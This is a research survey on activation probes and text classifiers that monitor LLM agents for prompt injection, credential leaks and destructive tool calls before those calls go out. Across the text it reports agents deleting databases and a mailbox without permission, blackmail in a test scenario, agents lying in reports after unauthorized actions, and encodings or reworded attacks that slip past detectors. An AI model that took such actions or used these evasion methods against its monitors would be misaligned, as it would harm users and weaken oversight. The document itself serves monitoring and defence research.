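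Training a text classifier doesn't necessarily solve this. Revankar and colleagues trained one on eight of nine families of encoding and tested it on the ninth, leaving out a different family each time. Its average AUROC was 0.846, but it fell to 0.295, worse than chance, on text that replaced words with others that sound alike.

CIFT runs before the model writes any output, so disguising the output cannot hide the request from it. Chauhan and Revankar tested it on ten disguises that they had left out of the probe's training, including Base64, ROT13, paraphrase and reversed text. CIFT's F1 score stayed stable on these, while the text detectors got worse. Much of this advantage comes from running early, and a text classifier that examined the prompt would share that part of it.

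The table's comparison also penalises text detectors when the model refuses. A refusal contains no password, so a detector is right not to flag it, but a test that labels every malicious prompt as an attack counts this as a miss. Revankar and colleagues had this problem with a probe that reads activations during the reply. In 1,266 attempts to make Qwen-14B leak an encoded credential, it did so only 35 times. The probe's AUROC was 0.640 over all the attempts and 1.000 on the 35 leaks.

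A second test, on a mixture of public attack benchmarks including AgentDojo, compared CIFT with a fairer baseline, a filter on the input text. The filter detected 60% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 15% and 120 milliseconds of added delay. CIFT alone detected 88%, with a false-positive rate of 1.5% and about 1 millisecond of added delay. This is the best evidence for the probe, though a stronger input classifier might narrow the gap.

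CIFT's 88% is also well below its result in the first test. There, its F1 of 0.990 required catching at least 98% of attacks, so the share it missed rose from at most 2% to 12% at the same false-positive rate. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, a harmless task with 20 model calls would have a 26% chance of at least one.

CIFT is one of three parts of a prototype. The second plants honeytokens, fake credentials whose appearance in the output reveals a leak, and sets its alarm threshold by conformal calibration, which uses scores from known cases. The third adds up estimated leakage over a conversation. It detected 90% of 50 synthetic conversations that leaked a secret slowly, compared with 12% for Llama Guard checking each turn separately. Together, the three parts detected 94% of attacks in the benchmark mixture, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. The ICML abstract gives a false-positive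 rate of 0.5% for the full system. The system raises an alarm whenever any part does, so 0.5% cannot be right if CIFT's own rate is 1.5% on the same prompts and at the same threshold.

### Giveaways at the last token

A probe that reads the final prompt token can separate malicious prompts from harmless ones by the last word alone if the two groups in a test tend to end with different words. A near-perfect score does not rule this out. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a probe for computer-use agents may have reached an AUC of 0.998 through surface shortcuts.

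Revankar and colleagues found that a probe could separate their malicious prompts from their harmless ones by the last token alone. They had 20 of each, all asking Qwen-7B to use a tool, and no malicious prompt ended with the same token as any harmless one. A probe on the embedding layer scored a perfect 1.000. That layer looks up a fixed vector for each token without using the rest of the prompt, so the probe must have been relying on the last token. When the researchers gave every prompt the same closing sentence, the score dropped to 0.500.

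The later layers passed the same check. Originally, only the malicious prompts contained a block of credentials, so the researchers added one to the harmless prompts too. With both the credentials and the last token matched, the average AUROC across the 28 layers was still 0.977. The test used only forty prompts, but it shows that the last token can carry information about the whole request. CIFT's 0.998 would be more convincing after a similar check. Chauhan and Revankar themselves say that scores this high need careful checks and independent replication.

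### Other models and known credentials

Chauhan and Revankar describe their figures as controlled laboratory results. They knew where each credential was when they inserted the attack, and they chose the reading positions to come after it. They warn that the high AUROC is not evidence that the probe would detect theft of arbitrary credentials in a working system. They did not test whether a probe trained on one model works on another.

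Even training a new probe for each model may not give consistent results. Revankar and colleagues' probe for encoded output produced no false alarms on Qwen-7B in a test of 46 harmless tasks, such as explaining Base64. The false-positive rate was 18.8% on Mistral-7B, and recalibrating with 200 explanations of encoding brought it below 5%. On Phi-3.5 the rate was 100%, and the researchers conclude that this model represents harmless and malicious encoding too similarly for any linear probe to separate them. The false-positive rate alone doesn't prove this, since a probe trained on harmless encoding tasks might separate the two.

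*The Model's Tell* (2026) describes a method for developers who cannot read a model's activations. The method needs only token probabilities. Before the model writes a reply, the method appends a sentence describing the suspected behavior, such as a statement that the model will obey the document instead of the user, and measures the probability the model assigns to that sentence.

### Credentials inside tool calls

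The prototype's most serious limit for agents is that it does not cover credentials passed in structured tool-call arguments. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot because many agents use credentials mainly in tool calls. Stopping before dispatch would also matter most there. Daly (2026) reports in *Phishing the agent* that security researchers at Okta, an identity-management company, saw an agent enter its email address, password, API key and GitHub token into a form on a mock website. Filters on the agent's written replies would not have examined that form.

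Research on leaks has paid less attention to tool-call arguments. *AgentLeak* (2026) lists them as one of seven channels through which an agent can leak data, but leaves them out of its large-scale test. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) includes a small workflow in which sensitive content leaks through the arguments.

The positions CIFT reads would still exist in an agent that replies with a tool call. But using a credential is often part of the agent's job. An agent that books travel through a company's service must send that service its key, while emailing the same key to a stranger would be theft. A probe that detects access to a credential would fire in both cases. Testing whether CIFT can tell them apart would require many harmless prompts in which the agent has to use the key. Chauhan and Revankar describe their harmless prompts as legitimate tool requests with non-secret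 retrieved content, which may be easier to distinguish from theft.

They suggest running the honeytoken and leakage checks on the arguments before dispatch. For some credentials, a simpler solution is for the application to keep the key out of the model's context and add it to the call at dispatch, so the model has no key to reveal.

Revankar and colleagues tested a related probe on credential theft through tools. They gave a Qwen-7B agent five tools and put credentials in its system prompt, then ran 81 attacks and 45 harmless tasks. Some attacks asked the agent to write out an encoded secret, and others asked it to have a tool do the encoding. A probe that read activations while the model wrote its reply flagged 31 attacks. The model refused another 27, and the probe missed the remaining 23. Reading activations at the last input token caught 19 of those 23, before the agent had written any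 tool call.

The researchers had not predicted that attacks would score lower than harmless tasks at this position. They propose that the score is high when the model plans to do the work itself and low when it plans to delegate. But the harmless prompts in their 40-prompt test also asked for tools, so the score may track something else about malicious requests. At the threshold they chose, the early reading alone flagged 60 of the 81 attacks and about 10% of the harmless tasks, so a breaker that blocked calls on that reading would stop those harmless tasks too.

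## Whether probes detect the coming action or only the attack

The banking and credential tests did not settle whether a probe predicts what the agent will do or only recognises the attack that the agent has just read. Three papers from 2026 address this question. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways of reading danger from activations and found that none gave a robust early warning. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang argue that a near-perfect score need not even show that a probe detects malicious content. Sinha reproduced the failure to give early warning on a new set of runs, then got a much better forecast by changing the training examples, but a classifier trained on the visible text did equally well. So even if the coming action can be predicted before the call, activations may not be needed to predict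 it.

### Three internal signals that gave no robust warning

Fomin and colleagues used a different open model and a different signal in each experiment. They began with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and a fine-tuned (further trained) copy of it. One direction in the activations separated the two versions with an AUROC of 1.000. They then tested the signal where a monitor would need it. The score stayed below its threshold in all 143 contexts just before the assistant's turn, and in all 342 cases where the model received the opening of an unsafe reply (a prefill) and continued the unsafe behavior.

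The second experiment examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of unsafe prefills. The activations predicted the prompt's domain almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behavior reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers trained on one domain and tested on another, they saw no benefit in five of six pairings.

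In the third, they put Gemma-3-27B-IT in a scenario where it could use a tool for blackmail, and measured its activations along directions that represent emotions. The readings made sense as descriptions of the scene. But when two prompts shared the same opening, the activations were indistinguishable until the first word that differed. The researchers also tried steering the model by adding directions to its activations to change its behavior. The effect of the emotion directions looked less specific once they compared it with the effects of directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

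These results are not equally strong evidence against activation breakers. The Qwen direction came from comparing two models, so it wasn't built to separate safe from unsafe moments within one model. A score can also rank cases correctly while staying below a threshold, so the zeros show that the alarm failed but don't rule out a signal. The Gemma result on shared openings holds for any causal model, for the same reason that Chauhan and Revankar couldn't read a password's own tokens. The Llama result is harder to dismiss because that probe was meant to predict future behavior. It found a moderate signal that mostly failed to carry over to new domains.

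### Controls for a probe that seems to detect attacks

Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a computer-use agent, working from screenshots of web pages, on 80 recorded tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark. At every step they supplied the correct earlier actions, so the agent's own mistakes could not accumulate. They inserted one attack per task, as a banner drawn on the screenshot, as text in the page's accessibility tree (the structured description that screen readers use), or as text returned by a tool. A linear probe distinguished attacked steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for the accessibility tree and 0.771 for tool text.

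The labels record only whether an injection is present, so even a genuine 0.998 would be a result about exposure. Li and colleagues proposed a protocol for checking whether it is genuine:

1. Fit a second classifier that never uses activations. Theirs had four inputs: the step number, the number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt is than its clean version. If this classifier matches the probe, the test cannot show that the probe responds to meaning.
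2. For attacks on the screen, draw three harmless banners at the same step and in the same place. One holds scrambled characters, one an ordinary instruction, and one is a coloured rectangle without text. Compare the real attack with each of them directly.
3. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks instead of single steps, since steps from one task resemble each other.
4. Limit the claim to what the controls support. If scrambled text scores like the attack, a researcher may write that the probe separates clean pages from this kind of attack, but not that it detects malicious content.

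The four-number classifier scored 1.000 on both kinds of text attack, beating the probe, which had 107,520 inputs. This score was almost guaranteed, because one of the four numbers, the extra length compared with the clean version, is zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one. Live traffic has no clean version to compare with, so an operator could use only the other three numbers.

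On the banners, where length gives little away, the harmless controls were more informative:

| Banner | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of the real attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Ordinary instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not tell the attack from scrambled text in the same typeface. It was somewhat better at telling the attack from ordinary instructions, and it scored the attack higher in 18 of the 20 test tasks, so it may be somewhat sensitive to content. Li and colleagues don't claim that the probe ignores meaning. They tested only five ordinary instructions, their scrambled text kept the attack's punctuation and capitals, and they added the controls after seeing the 0.998 result.

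Kale and Vishwanath applied similar controls to their six text agents. For each attack, they built a "clean twin", which was the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also built a look-alike, which put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. At the default threshold of 0.5, an ordinary probe flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes. After they added twins and look-alikes to the training data and used a better-regularized classifier, these figures fell to 17% and 11%. The AUROC for distinguishing attacks from their own twins rose from 0.87 to 0.98.

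So the ordinary probe had learned to detect partly the injection itself and partly its position and formatting, and better negative examples removed much of its reliance on the latter two. The transfer results of Dong and colleagues are also consistent with a real exposure signal. Their probe for GLM-5.2 was trained on a single combination of tasks, attack and system prompt and still reached 0.944 on unfamiliar ones. Transfer alone wouldn't prove that the signal is real, since injections may appear at similar positions in the new tasks too.

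### Exposure and commitment in one table

Sinha asked whether changing the training examples could also help a probe predict the agent's decision. The main test used 40 user tasks from AgentDojo's office workspace, each presented without an attack and with each of six attacker goals. In one case, the user asks when her next yoga class is, text in the calendar tells the agent to delete file 13, and Qwen2.5-7B writes a call to delete it. Sinha counted a run as unsafe if the agent's first tool call named a tool that served the attacker's goal.

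The probe trained in the usual way, on unsafe runs against all others. The table shows how many runs of each kind it flagged before the step with the tool call:

| | Unsafe tool call | No unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Injection in the context | 141 of 141 flagged | 99 of 99 flagged |
| No injection | no runs | 18 of 40 flagged |

In the top row of the table, the probe did not separate agents that obeyed the attack from agents that resisted it. The first cell alone would give the impression that the monitor caught every unsafe action early. None of the agents in the right-hand column did anything unsafe, so that column isolates the effect of exposure to the attack. There, the probe ranked every attacked run above every clean one (AUROC 1.000), and the 18 false alarms came from a badly placed threshold.

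Sinha's "double stratification" applies this division in both evaluation and training. In evaluation, comparing cells within the top row measures commitment, and comparing cells within the right-hand column measures exposure. In training, the usual contrast sets the top-left cell against all the others, so a probe can lower its error by learning exposure alone. The commitment contrast sets the top-left cell against only the top-right one. Every example then contains an injection, so detecting one no longer helps the probe. A probe that compares attacked with clean runs may also respond to an imminent tool call of any kind, which other researchers have detected with no attacker present. The commitment contrast removes part of this possible confusion.

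Under the usual contrast, the probe's AUROC for commitment before the action was 0.672. Under the commitment contrast, a logistic probe reached 0.853. It detected commitment at both steps before the call, with AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.871. Two steps is the longest lead the design allows, because each case has three steps and the model generates its only tool call at the third. The result therefore provides little evidence about warnings several tool calls ahead.

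The rise from 0.672 to 0.853 came from training on attacked runs only and switching to logistic regression. The first probe averaged the activations of each group and scored a run by the nearer average. Retrained on attacked runs only, that method reached 0.763, and logistic regression added the other half of the gain. On this evidence, the choice of classifier mattered about as much as the training contrast, which Sinha describes as the dominant bottleneck.

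### Two more models, new tasks and new attacks

Ordinary cross-validation can inflate these scores. Each user task appears with several attacker goals, so if some of its cases are in the training data, a classifier can do well on the others by learning that the agent tends to comply with the attacker on that task. To control for this leakage, Sinha also split the data so that all cases of a user task were in either the training data or the test data. The table gives these stricter scores in brackets. The text classifier uses TF-IDF, which here means counting words and word pairs in the visible context and giving less weight to those that are common across cases.

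| Model | Usual training: exposure | Usual training: unsafe call | Attacked runs only: unsafe call | Text classifier: unsafe call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 (0.795) | 0.855 (0.780) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 (0.856) | 0.945 (0.806) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 (0.905) | 0.921 (0.905) |

With the usual training, the probe learned mostly exposure on Qwen and both exposure and commitment on OLMo. On Mistral it predicted unsafe calls fairly well but ranked exposure backwards, usually scoring clean runs above attacked runs in which the agent resisted. Sinha points out that attacked runs made up 313 of Mistral's 353 negative examples, which gave the probe little training signal for exposure. That can't be the whole explanation, because the proportion was nearly the same for OLMo (279 of 319), where the probe still learned exposure.

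Training on attacked runs produced a useful ranking on all three models, and the ranking remained useful under the stricter split. The OLMo results complicate Sinha's explanation for this. On OLMo, the nearest-average probe scored 0.785 with the usual training and 0.792 with attacked runs only, so almost all of the improvement to 0.912 came from the better classifier.

New attacks and settings were harder for the monitors. Sinha fitted the Qwen monitors on the 240 attacked workspace runs and tested them on four other attack wordings. The logistic probe fell to 0.572, close to chance, while the nearest-average probe scored 0.756 and the text classifier 0.794. On AgentDojo's travel suite, the nearest-average probe scored highest at 0.837, followed by the text classifier at 0.717 and the logistic probe at 0.684. The travel runs included only 15 unsafe calls, and Sinha chose nearest-average as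 the main monitor after seeing these results. With both test sets pooled, the nearest-average probe scored 0.724 and the text classifier 0.723.

Even on familiar tasks, the ranking was not good enough for an automatic stop. At a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe calls, the logistic probe also flagged 34.3% of the 99 attacked runs in which Qwen behaved safely. Sinha did not measure how often the retrained probes would flag clean traffic. An operator could run an exposure check first, so that the probes score only contexts with an injection.

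The two sides' results are closer than their titles suggest. Fomin and colleagues' best behavioral probe reached 0.801, and Sinha's reached 0.795 on unseen user tasks. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but both found a moderate signal that could collapse in a new setting. Sinha offers the training contrast as one possible explanation for the earlier negative results, but did not rerun that data. This explanation fits the Qwen direction, which came from a contrast between models, but fits the Llama probe less well because that probe already targeted behavior.

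### The same forecast from text

On Qwen, the difference between the logistic probe and the text classifier was −0.003 with ordinary folds and +0.007 with user tasks kept apart, and both intervals included zero. Sinha first tried a weaker text classifier that scored only 0.673 on unseen tasks, and the activations would have looked clearly better against that baseline.

A rule that checked the tool name in the finished call caught all 141 unsafe actions, with no lead time. The rule was certain to catch them all because Sinha defined an unsafe action by its tool name.

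Qwen predicted its own behavior poorly. Sinha showed the model the same visible context and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to comply with the injection. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.615, and 0.442 on the four other attack wordings. Yet Qwen detected the presence of an injection almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.969 on every test set. An operator who validated this judge on attacked and clean runs could therefore approve it as a hijack detector even though it barely predicted compliance. The comparison with the probe is uneven because only the probe had labelled examples. Sinha also tested only this 7-billion-parameter model judging itself, so a stronger judge might do better.

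Translating the activations into words did not help much either. Sinha used a natural language autoencoder, a system trained to describe activations in words. A classifier given one description per activation predicted the unsafe call with an AUROC of 0.570, which rose to 0.704 with three descriptions. For the yoga question, one description mentioned a savings balance that appeared nowhere in the task.

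Other comparisons also find trained text classifiers close behind the probes or level with them. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, removed the attacker and varied authorization instead. Each of their tasks had two versions that differed in one fact, such as a line of policy, which decided whether the agent was allowed to take a certain action. A probe could therefore not succeed by recognising the action itself. The table gives AUROCs pooled over four open models:

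| What the monitor had to separate | Activation probe | Trained text classifier | Untrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later violation or none, read just after the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Violation or a different action, read just before the call | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Violation or the same action with permission, read just before the call | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

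The probe's early lead was statistically reliable, but 0.580 is too close to chance to use for halting tool calls. Just before the call, the probe was best at distinguishing a violation from unrelated actions, but both text monitors were better at the harder task of distinguishing it from the same action when permitted. By then, the agent had written out its plan, and the permission was in the text.

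The choice of negatives also mattered in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026). One agent held a secret, such as a deployment token, and another pressed it for up to 20 rounds to reveal it. Raghav compared each leaking call with other calls from the same scenario and round, so that pressure alone could not explain a high score. On new Qwen3-32B episodes, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 just before the leaking call and a trained text classifier reached 0.96, a difference within the noise. An untrained commercial monitor scored 0.75. In the development episodes, the probe's AUROC was 0.96 at the leaking call but 0.75 one call earlier.

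Raghav then allowed the agent to share the secret. Right after the agent read the value, the probe's score crossed the threshold for 97% to 100% of the disclosures that followed, whether permitted or forbidden. The probe had detected a coming disclosure, not just exposure to pressure, but a breaker must also distinguish forbidden disclosures from permitted ones.

Text baselines can also be too weak. *Why2Speak* (2026), which examines how models decide whether to intervene or abstain, reports that probes beat a text classifier modestly before the model reasoned and substantially afterwards. But the classifier received only the prompt, while the later activations could also reflect the reasoning. The larger gap therefore doesn't show that probes would beat a monitor that reads the reasoning.

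### How much is settled when the agent reads the attack

A probe at the tool-result position can predict the action only as far as the context has already settled it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured that limit. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the moment when the agent first read an injection, then let the agent continue several times from the identical context. If p(s) is the probability that the agent obeys from context s, and ȳ is the average rate of obedience, the share of the variation that the context settles is:

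V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

Suppose there are two equally likely contexts, and the agent obeys 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. The average obedience rate is 0.5, the variance between contexts is 0.16 and the total variance is 0.25, so V is 0.64. If the agent always obeyed in some contexts and never obeyed in the rest, V would be 1.

For Qwen3-8B, V across the four AgentDojo suites was 0.91 with reasoning off and 0.62 with it on. In the banking suite, the context alone explained 66% of the variation. This share rose to 78% once the agent had written 30% of its reasoning, and to 87% at 70%. The effect varied by model and attack. For a banking attack that openly told the agent to ignore its instructions, V was still 0.88 with reasoning on.

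Sinha's Qwen agent always took its most probable next token, so each context led to one outcome. That suits an experiment on whether a signal exists, but a deployed agent would usually have some randomness. Jia and colleagues propose a stricter test for monitors of agents that reason, which compares obedient and resistant runs only when they started from the same context. A probe at the tool-result position gives both runs the same score, so its AUROC on this test is exactly 0.5. A monitor can achieve a higher AUROC only by using what the agent generated afterwards.

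On that test, activation probes did not reliably beat a TF-IDF classifier in the first 20% of the reasoning. The differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.03, and every interval included zero. At the moment of reading, neither method extracted all the available information. When trained on other user tasks, the two methods reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80, while repeated runs showed that 0.83 to 0.99 was possible. A better monitor using activations or text could close some of that gap.

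Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can miss a coming action, as happened in one banking run. The injection told the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had discussed an old bill and an unclear request but had not mentioned a password. All six language-model monitors that read the reasoning scored the run near zero, yet that run and all four continuations from the same point went on to change the password. A check that instead judged the tool calls in simulated continuations scored the run as near certain.

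### Where activations still add something

In detecting exposure, Sinha's activation probe scored 1.000 on Qwen, against 0.908 for the best trained text classifier. The untrained Qwen judge reached 0.985 on the same cases, so much of the probe's advantage over a language model is that it needs less compute. Activations also remain available when an operator strips sensitive content from the logs.

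The probe may also have an advantage when the operator has no data from a new application for calibration. Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds on familiar applications and then tested the monitors on unfamiliar ones. The probe caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while a text classifier caught 38%. When they reset the thresholds using normal traffic from the new application, the text classifier caught 87% and the probe caught 74%.

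Probes are also worth keeping because an agent can hide its reasoning. Fayyazi and colleagues told an agent to keep permissions out of its monitored reasoning, then tried to predict whether it would lie in its final report after an unauthorized action. A probe scored 0.809, a trained text classifier 0.777, and a language model reading the reasoning 0.652. The probe's lead over the classifier could be due to noise.

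Sceptics have their strongest case against the claim that probes have privileged access to an agent's intentions. A probe can score 1.000 on the contrast that produced it and still give no warning, and when a trained probe does predict the action, text usually supports a similar prediction. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that attacked runs of the same kind differ before the call, on three model families and on unseen user tasks, and that a probe can detect some of that difference using numbers the model computes anyway. Fayyazi and colleagues add support from AgentDojo. Their probe for unauthorized actions did not fire when an injection posed as the user's own request. After they calibrated it on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it separated agents that followed an injection from agents that had only read one or had none to read, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98. They took this reading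 after the agent's reasoning and just before the call.

None of Sinha's attacks adapted to the monitor. An attacker who knew about it could look for wording that still hijacks the agent but suppresses the signal or keeps the score below the threshold. Sinha therefore treats all the reported AUROCs as upper bounds.

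## Probes for harmful tool calls when there is no attacker

An agent can do serious damage even when nobody is attacking it. Security Magazine reported on an agent that deleted a company's database volume, with no confirmation step to stop it. When someone asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, which developers use for testing, and had not checked. An exposure probe can't detect a case like this because the context contains no injected text. A breaker would have to recognize the dangerous call itself while letting through the many legitimate calls the agent makes during the same job.

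### Early signs that a call is coming

A probe can often predict whether a model will call a tool before the model has written anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two models that write out their reasoning before they act. A linear probe on the activation just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth. The predictions got worse early in the reasoning and were nearly perfect by the end.

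Some of that score may come from the prompts. One benchmark includes prompts that offer no tools at all, and in the other, the no-call cases are those where the tools don't fit the request. To test whether the signal also influences the decision, the researchers took the direction v from the average activation before no-call replies to the average before calls, and added it to the model's activations as it ran:

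h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. At the strongest settings, adding the direction flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the sign of α. A direction taken from unrelated true-or-false questions flipped none. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. The model normally declined, but with the direction added, its output said the user must have wanted the volume set, and it set the volume to 100.

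Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained a probe to predict whether a model needs a tool, rather than whether a call is harmful. They made each model answer without tools and labeled a task as needing one if the model failed. A probe at the last input token predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 on six models. The models often called tools even when they didn't need them. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also found that a linear probe can read both the need for a tool and the decision to call one, and that the two often don't match.

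Sun and colleagues then used the score to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, stating that the model did or did not need a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The method saves money by avoiding unnecessary calls, and wrongly making or skipping a call usually does little harm in this setting.

These signals can make a danger probe look better than it is. Suppose a developer compares steps where the agent deleted something with a random sample of harmless steps, 70% of which are plain replies and 30% tool calls. A probe that detected only an imminent tool call would score every deletion above the plain replies and the same as the harmless tool calls. Its AUROC would be 0.70 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.85, even though it detected nothing about danger. To avoid this, the developer has to compare harmful calls with harmless calls, preferably to the same tool.

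### Tool-Need and Tool-Risk

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) avoid part of this problem by training two probes. The Tool-Need Probe predicts whether the next step requires a tool. The Tool-Risk Probe, trained only on steps with a tool call, predicts whether the call's risk is low, medium or high. Tatsat and Shater work at Barclays, a bank, and want a monitor that an auditor can inspect.

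For that reason their probes do not read activations directly. They read the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

z = φ(W h + b)

Here h is the activation, averaged over the last 32 tokens before the action, W and b are learned, and φ sets most of the numbers in z to zero. Each number in z is called a feature, and ideally it responds to one recognizable thing, such as passwords. Tatsat and Shater encode activations from six layers of GPT-OSS 20B and four of Gemma 3 27B, join the features from each model's layers, and fit a logistic classifier to 200 to 2,000 selected features.

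The training data are recorded agent runs from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset, with risk labels determined by keywords. Search and lookup tools count as low risk (920 tools), tools that create or write something limited count as medium (27), and tools for logging in, sending messages or running commands count as high (21). The borders are rough, since "run-code" is medium but "python_exec" is high. Every email counts as high risk, whoever receives it. An application could get the tier right every time by looking up the tool's name in the finished call, so on these labels the probe's only possible advantage is answering earlier. The labels also don't capture the agent's choice of volume, which is what made the database deletion a disaster.

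The last three rows of this table follow from the counts that Tatsat and Shater report on held-out data:

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Need accuracy | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool-Risk accuracy | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of always answering "low risk" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk calls rated high | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |
| Other calls rated high | 20 of 918 | 30 of 915 |

Most calls in the data are lookups, so a classifier that always answers "low risk" (third row) comes close to the Tool-Risk accuracy. The last two rows are more useful for judging a breaker. A breaker that stopped every call the GPT-OSS probe rated high would catch 71% of high-risk calls and stop 2.2% of the others. The probe rated 17 of the 20 missed high-risk calls as low risk.

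The Tool-Need result is also weaker evidence that the probe predicts the model's next action than it may appear, because the labels come from the actions recorded in the dataset, not from what GPT-OSS itself does. When Tatsat and Shater let GPT-OSS act on the held-out tasks, it failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe flagged about 75% of these missed steps as needing a tool, close to the 74% it flagged among all steps that needed one in the earlier test. If it were detecting the model's upcoming call, it should have flagged a smaller share of the steps where the model made no call. It seems to detect whether the task requires a tool, much like the probe of Sun and colleagues. It is therefore a reasonable way to catch missed calls, but a poor basis for stopping calls the model is about to make.

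The Tool-Risk Probe may likewise be detecting the subject of the conversation. Its strongest features in Gemma respond to usernames, passwords and logins. In a simulated trading session from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the GPT-OSS probe rated all five steps high risk, including two that only looked up an order and an account. Across the sample from that benchmark, its ratings matched the assigned tiers 46.6% of the time.

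Tatsat and Shater tested the Tool-Need Probe by setting its highest-ranked features to zero and running it again. Removing ten features changed the probe's answer on four of ten steps for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed it on one of ten for Gemma. These figures are rough because each model was tested on only ten steps. The test changes only the probe's input, so it can show which features the probe relies on but not what causes the model to call a tool, as Tatsat and Shater acknowledge. Esakkiraja and colleagues' intervention does address the cause, because they changed the activations while the model was running.

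The SAE makes the probes less accurate. Plain probes on the same models' activations raised Tool-Need accuracy to 81.8% on GPT-OSS and 81.0% on Gemma. On GPT-OSS, the plain Tool-Risk probe caught 64 of 83 high-risk calls and wrongly rated 8 of the 881 other calls as high-risk. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because the SAE provides features that an auditor can look up. Some of these features, such as "password generation", would help an auditor, but the top five for risk on GPT-OSS also include "motivation / overcoming challenges". They propose connecting the scores to a step that allows, reviews or blocks each call, but they did not test the effect of blocking.

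### Destructive actions during routine work

The security company Zenity has looked for a warning sign that an agent is about to do something destructive. Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* begins with cases such as an agent that emptied a security researcher's mailbox after she had told it to confirm before deleting. The post sensibly requires a detector to fire before the action, rarely interrupt normal work, and catch actions that the agent never mentions in its reasoning.

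None of the company's three experiments met those conditions, and none involved deleting a database. They appear to be the ones Fomin and colleagues published, though the post adds some detail. The most promising experiment tested a probe on unsafe prefills, using 500 questions about medicine, law and security, each with a subtly harmful answer. The model received the first 15%, 25%, 40% or 55% of that answer and usually corrected itself, so always predicting a correction would have been right about 76% of the time. The probe was only slightly more accurate than that. The post gives no false-alarm rate.

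The post also reports that in the blackmail scenario, steering with a "desperate" direction raised the rate of blackmail from about 5% to 20%, but a random direction of the same size raised it to about 17%, and one for geography did about as much. Esakkiraja and colleagues tried a single unrelated direction, which is reassuring but limited compared with these checks.

Zenity Labs concludes that a detector can work only on data similar to its training data, so each agent needs its own detector. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells security for AI agents. The post recommends hiring a vendor that knows the customer's data, and Zenity's *An Agent Doesn't Need to Be Hacked to Delete Your Database* advertises a product for stopping such actions. Still, the probe's failure to transfer between domains is some evidence for the conclusion.

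A much stronger result comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, Sarfati ran a coding agent 300 times on real software bugs, with a command line as its only tool. After each of the agent's 7,914 commands, the test software compared the files with a snapshot from the start of the run. A command counted as an overwrite if it changed or removed a file that had existed at the start, and 546 commands did.

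The probe read the token that opens a tool call, before the agent had written any of the command. Sarfati paired nearly every overwrite with a harmless command of the same type, from a similar point in a different run. The probe therefore could not succeed just by detecting that a call was coming, since every example had one, or that the command was a Python script, since Python overwrites had Python partners. On 350 calls from software projects absent from its training data, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.986 and ranked the overwrite above its partner in 97.7% of pairs. A classifier that used only the step number, the prompt length and whether the agent had written any reasoning scored 0.576, and a probe for Python commands scored 0.655.

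The agent wrote no reasoning before 55% of these calls, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would have nothing to judge in those cases. Only 12.8% of the agent's Python commands changed an existing file, so the command's type alone doesn't show whether a call will change one. Sarfati reports that the probe beat every method of reading the reasoning, including a language model judge. A classifier that read the whole conversation would be harder to beat, since an agent may announce a fix several steps before applying it.

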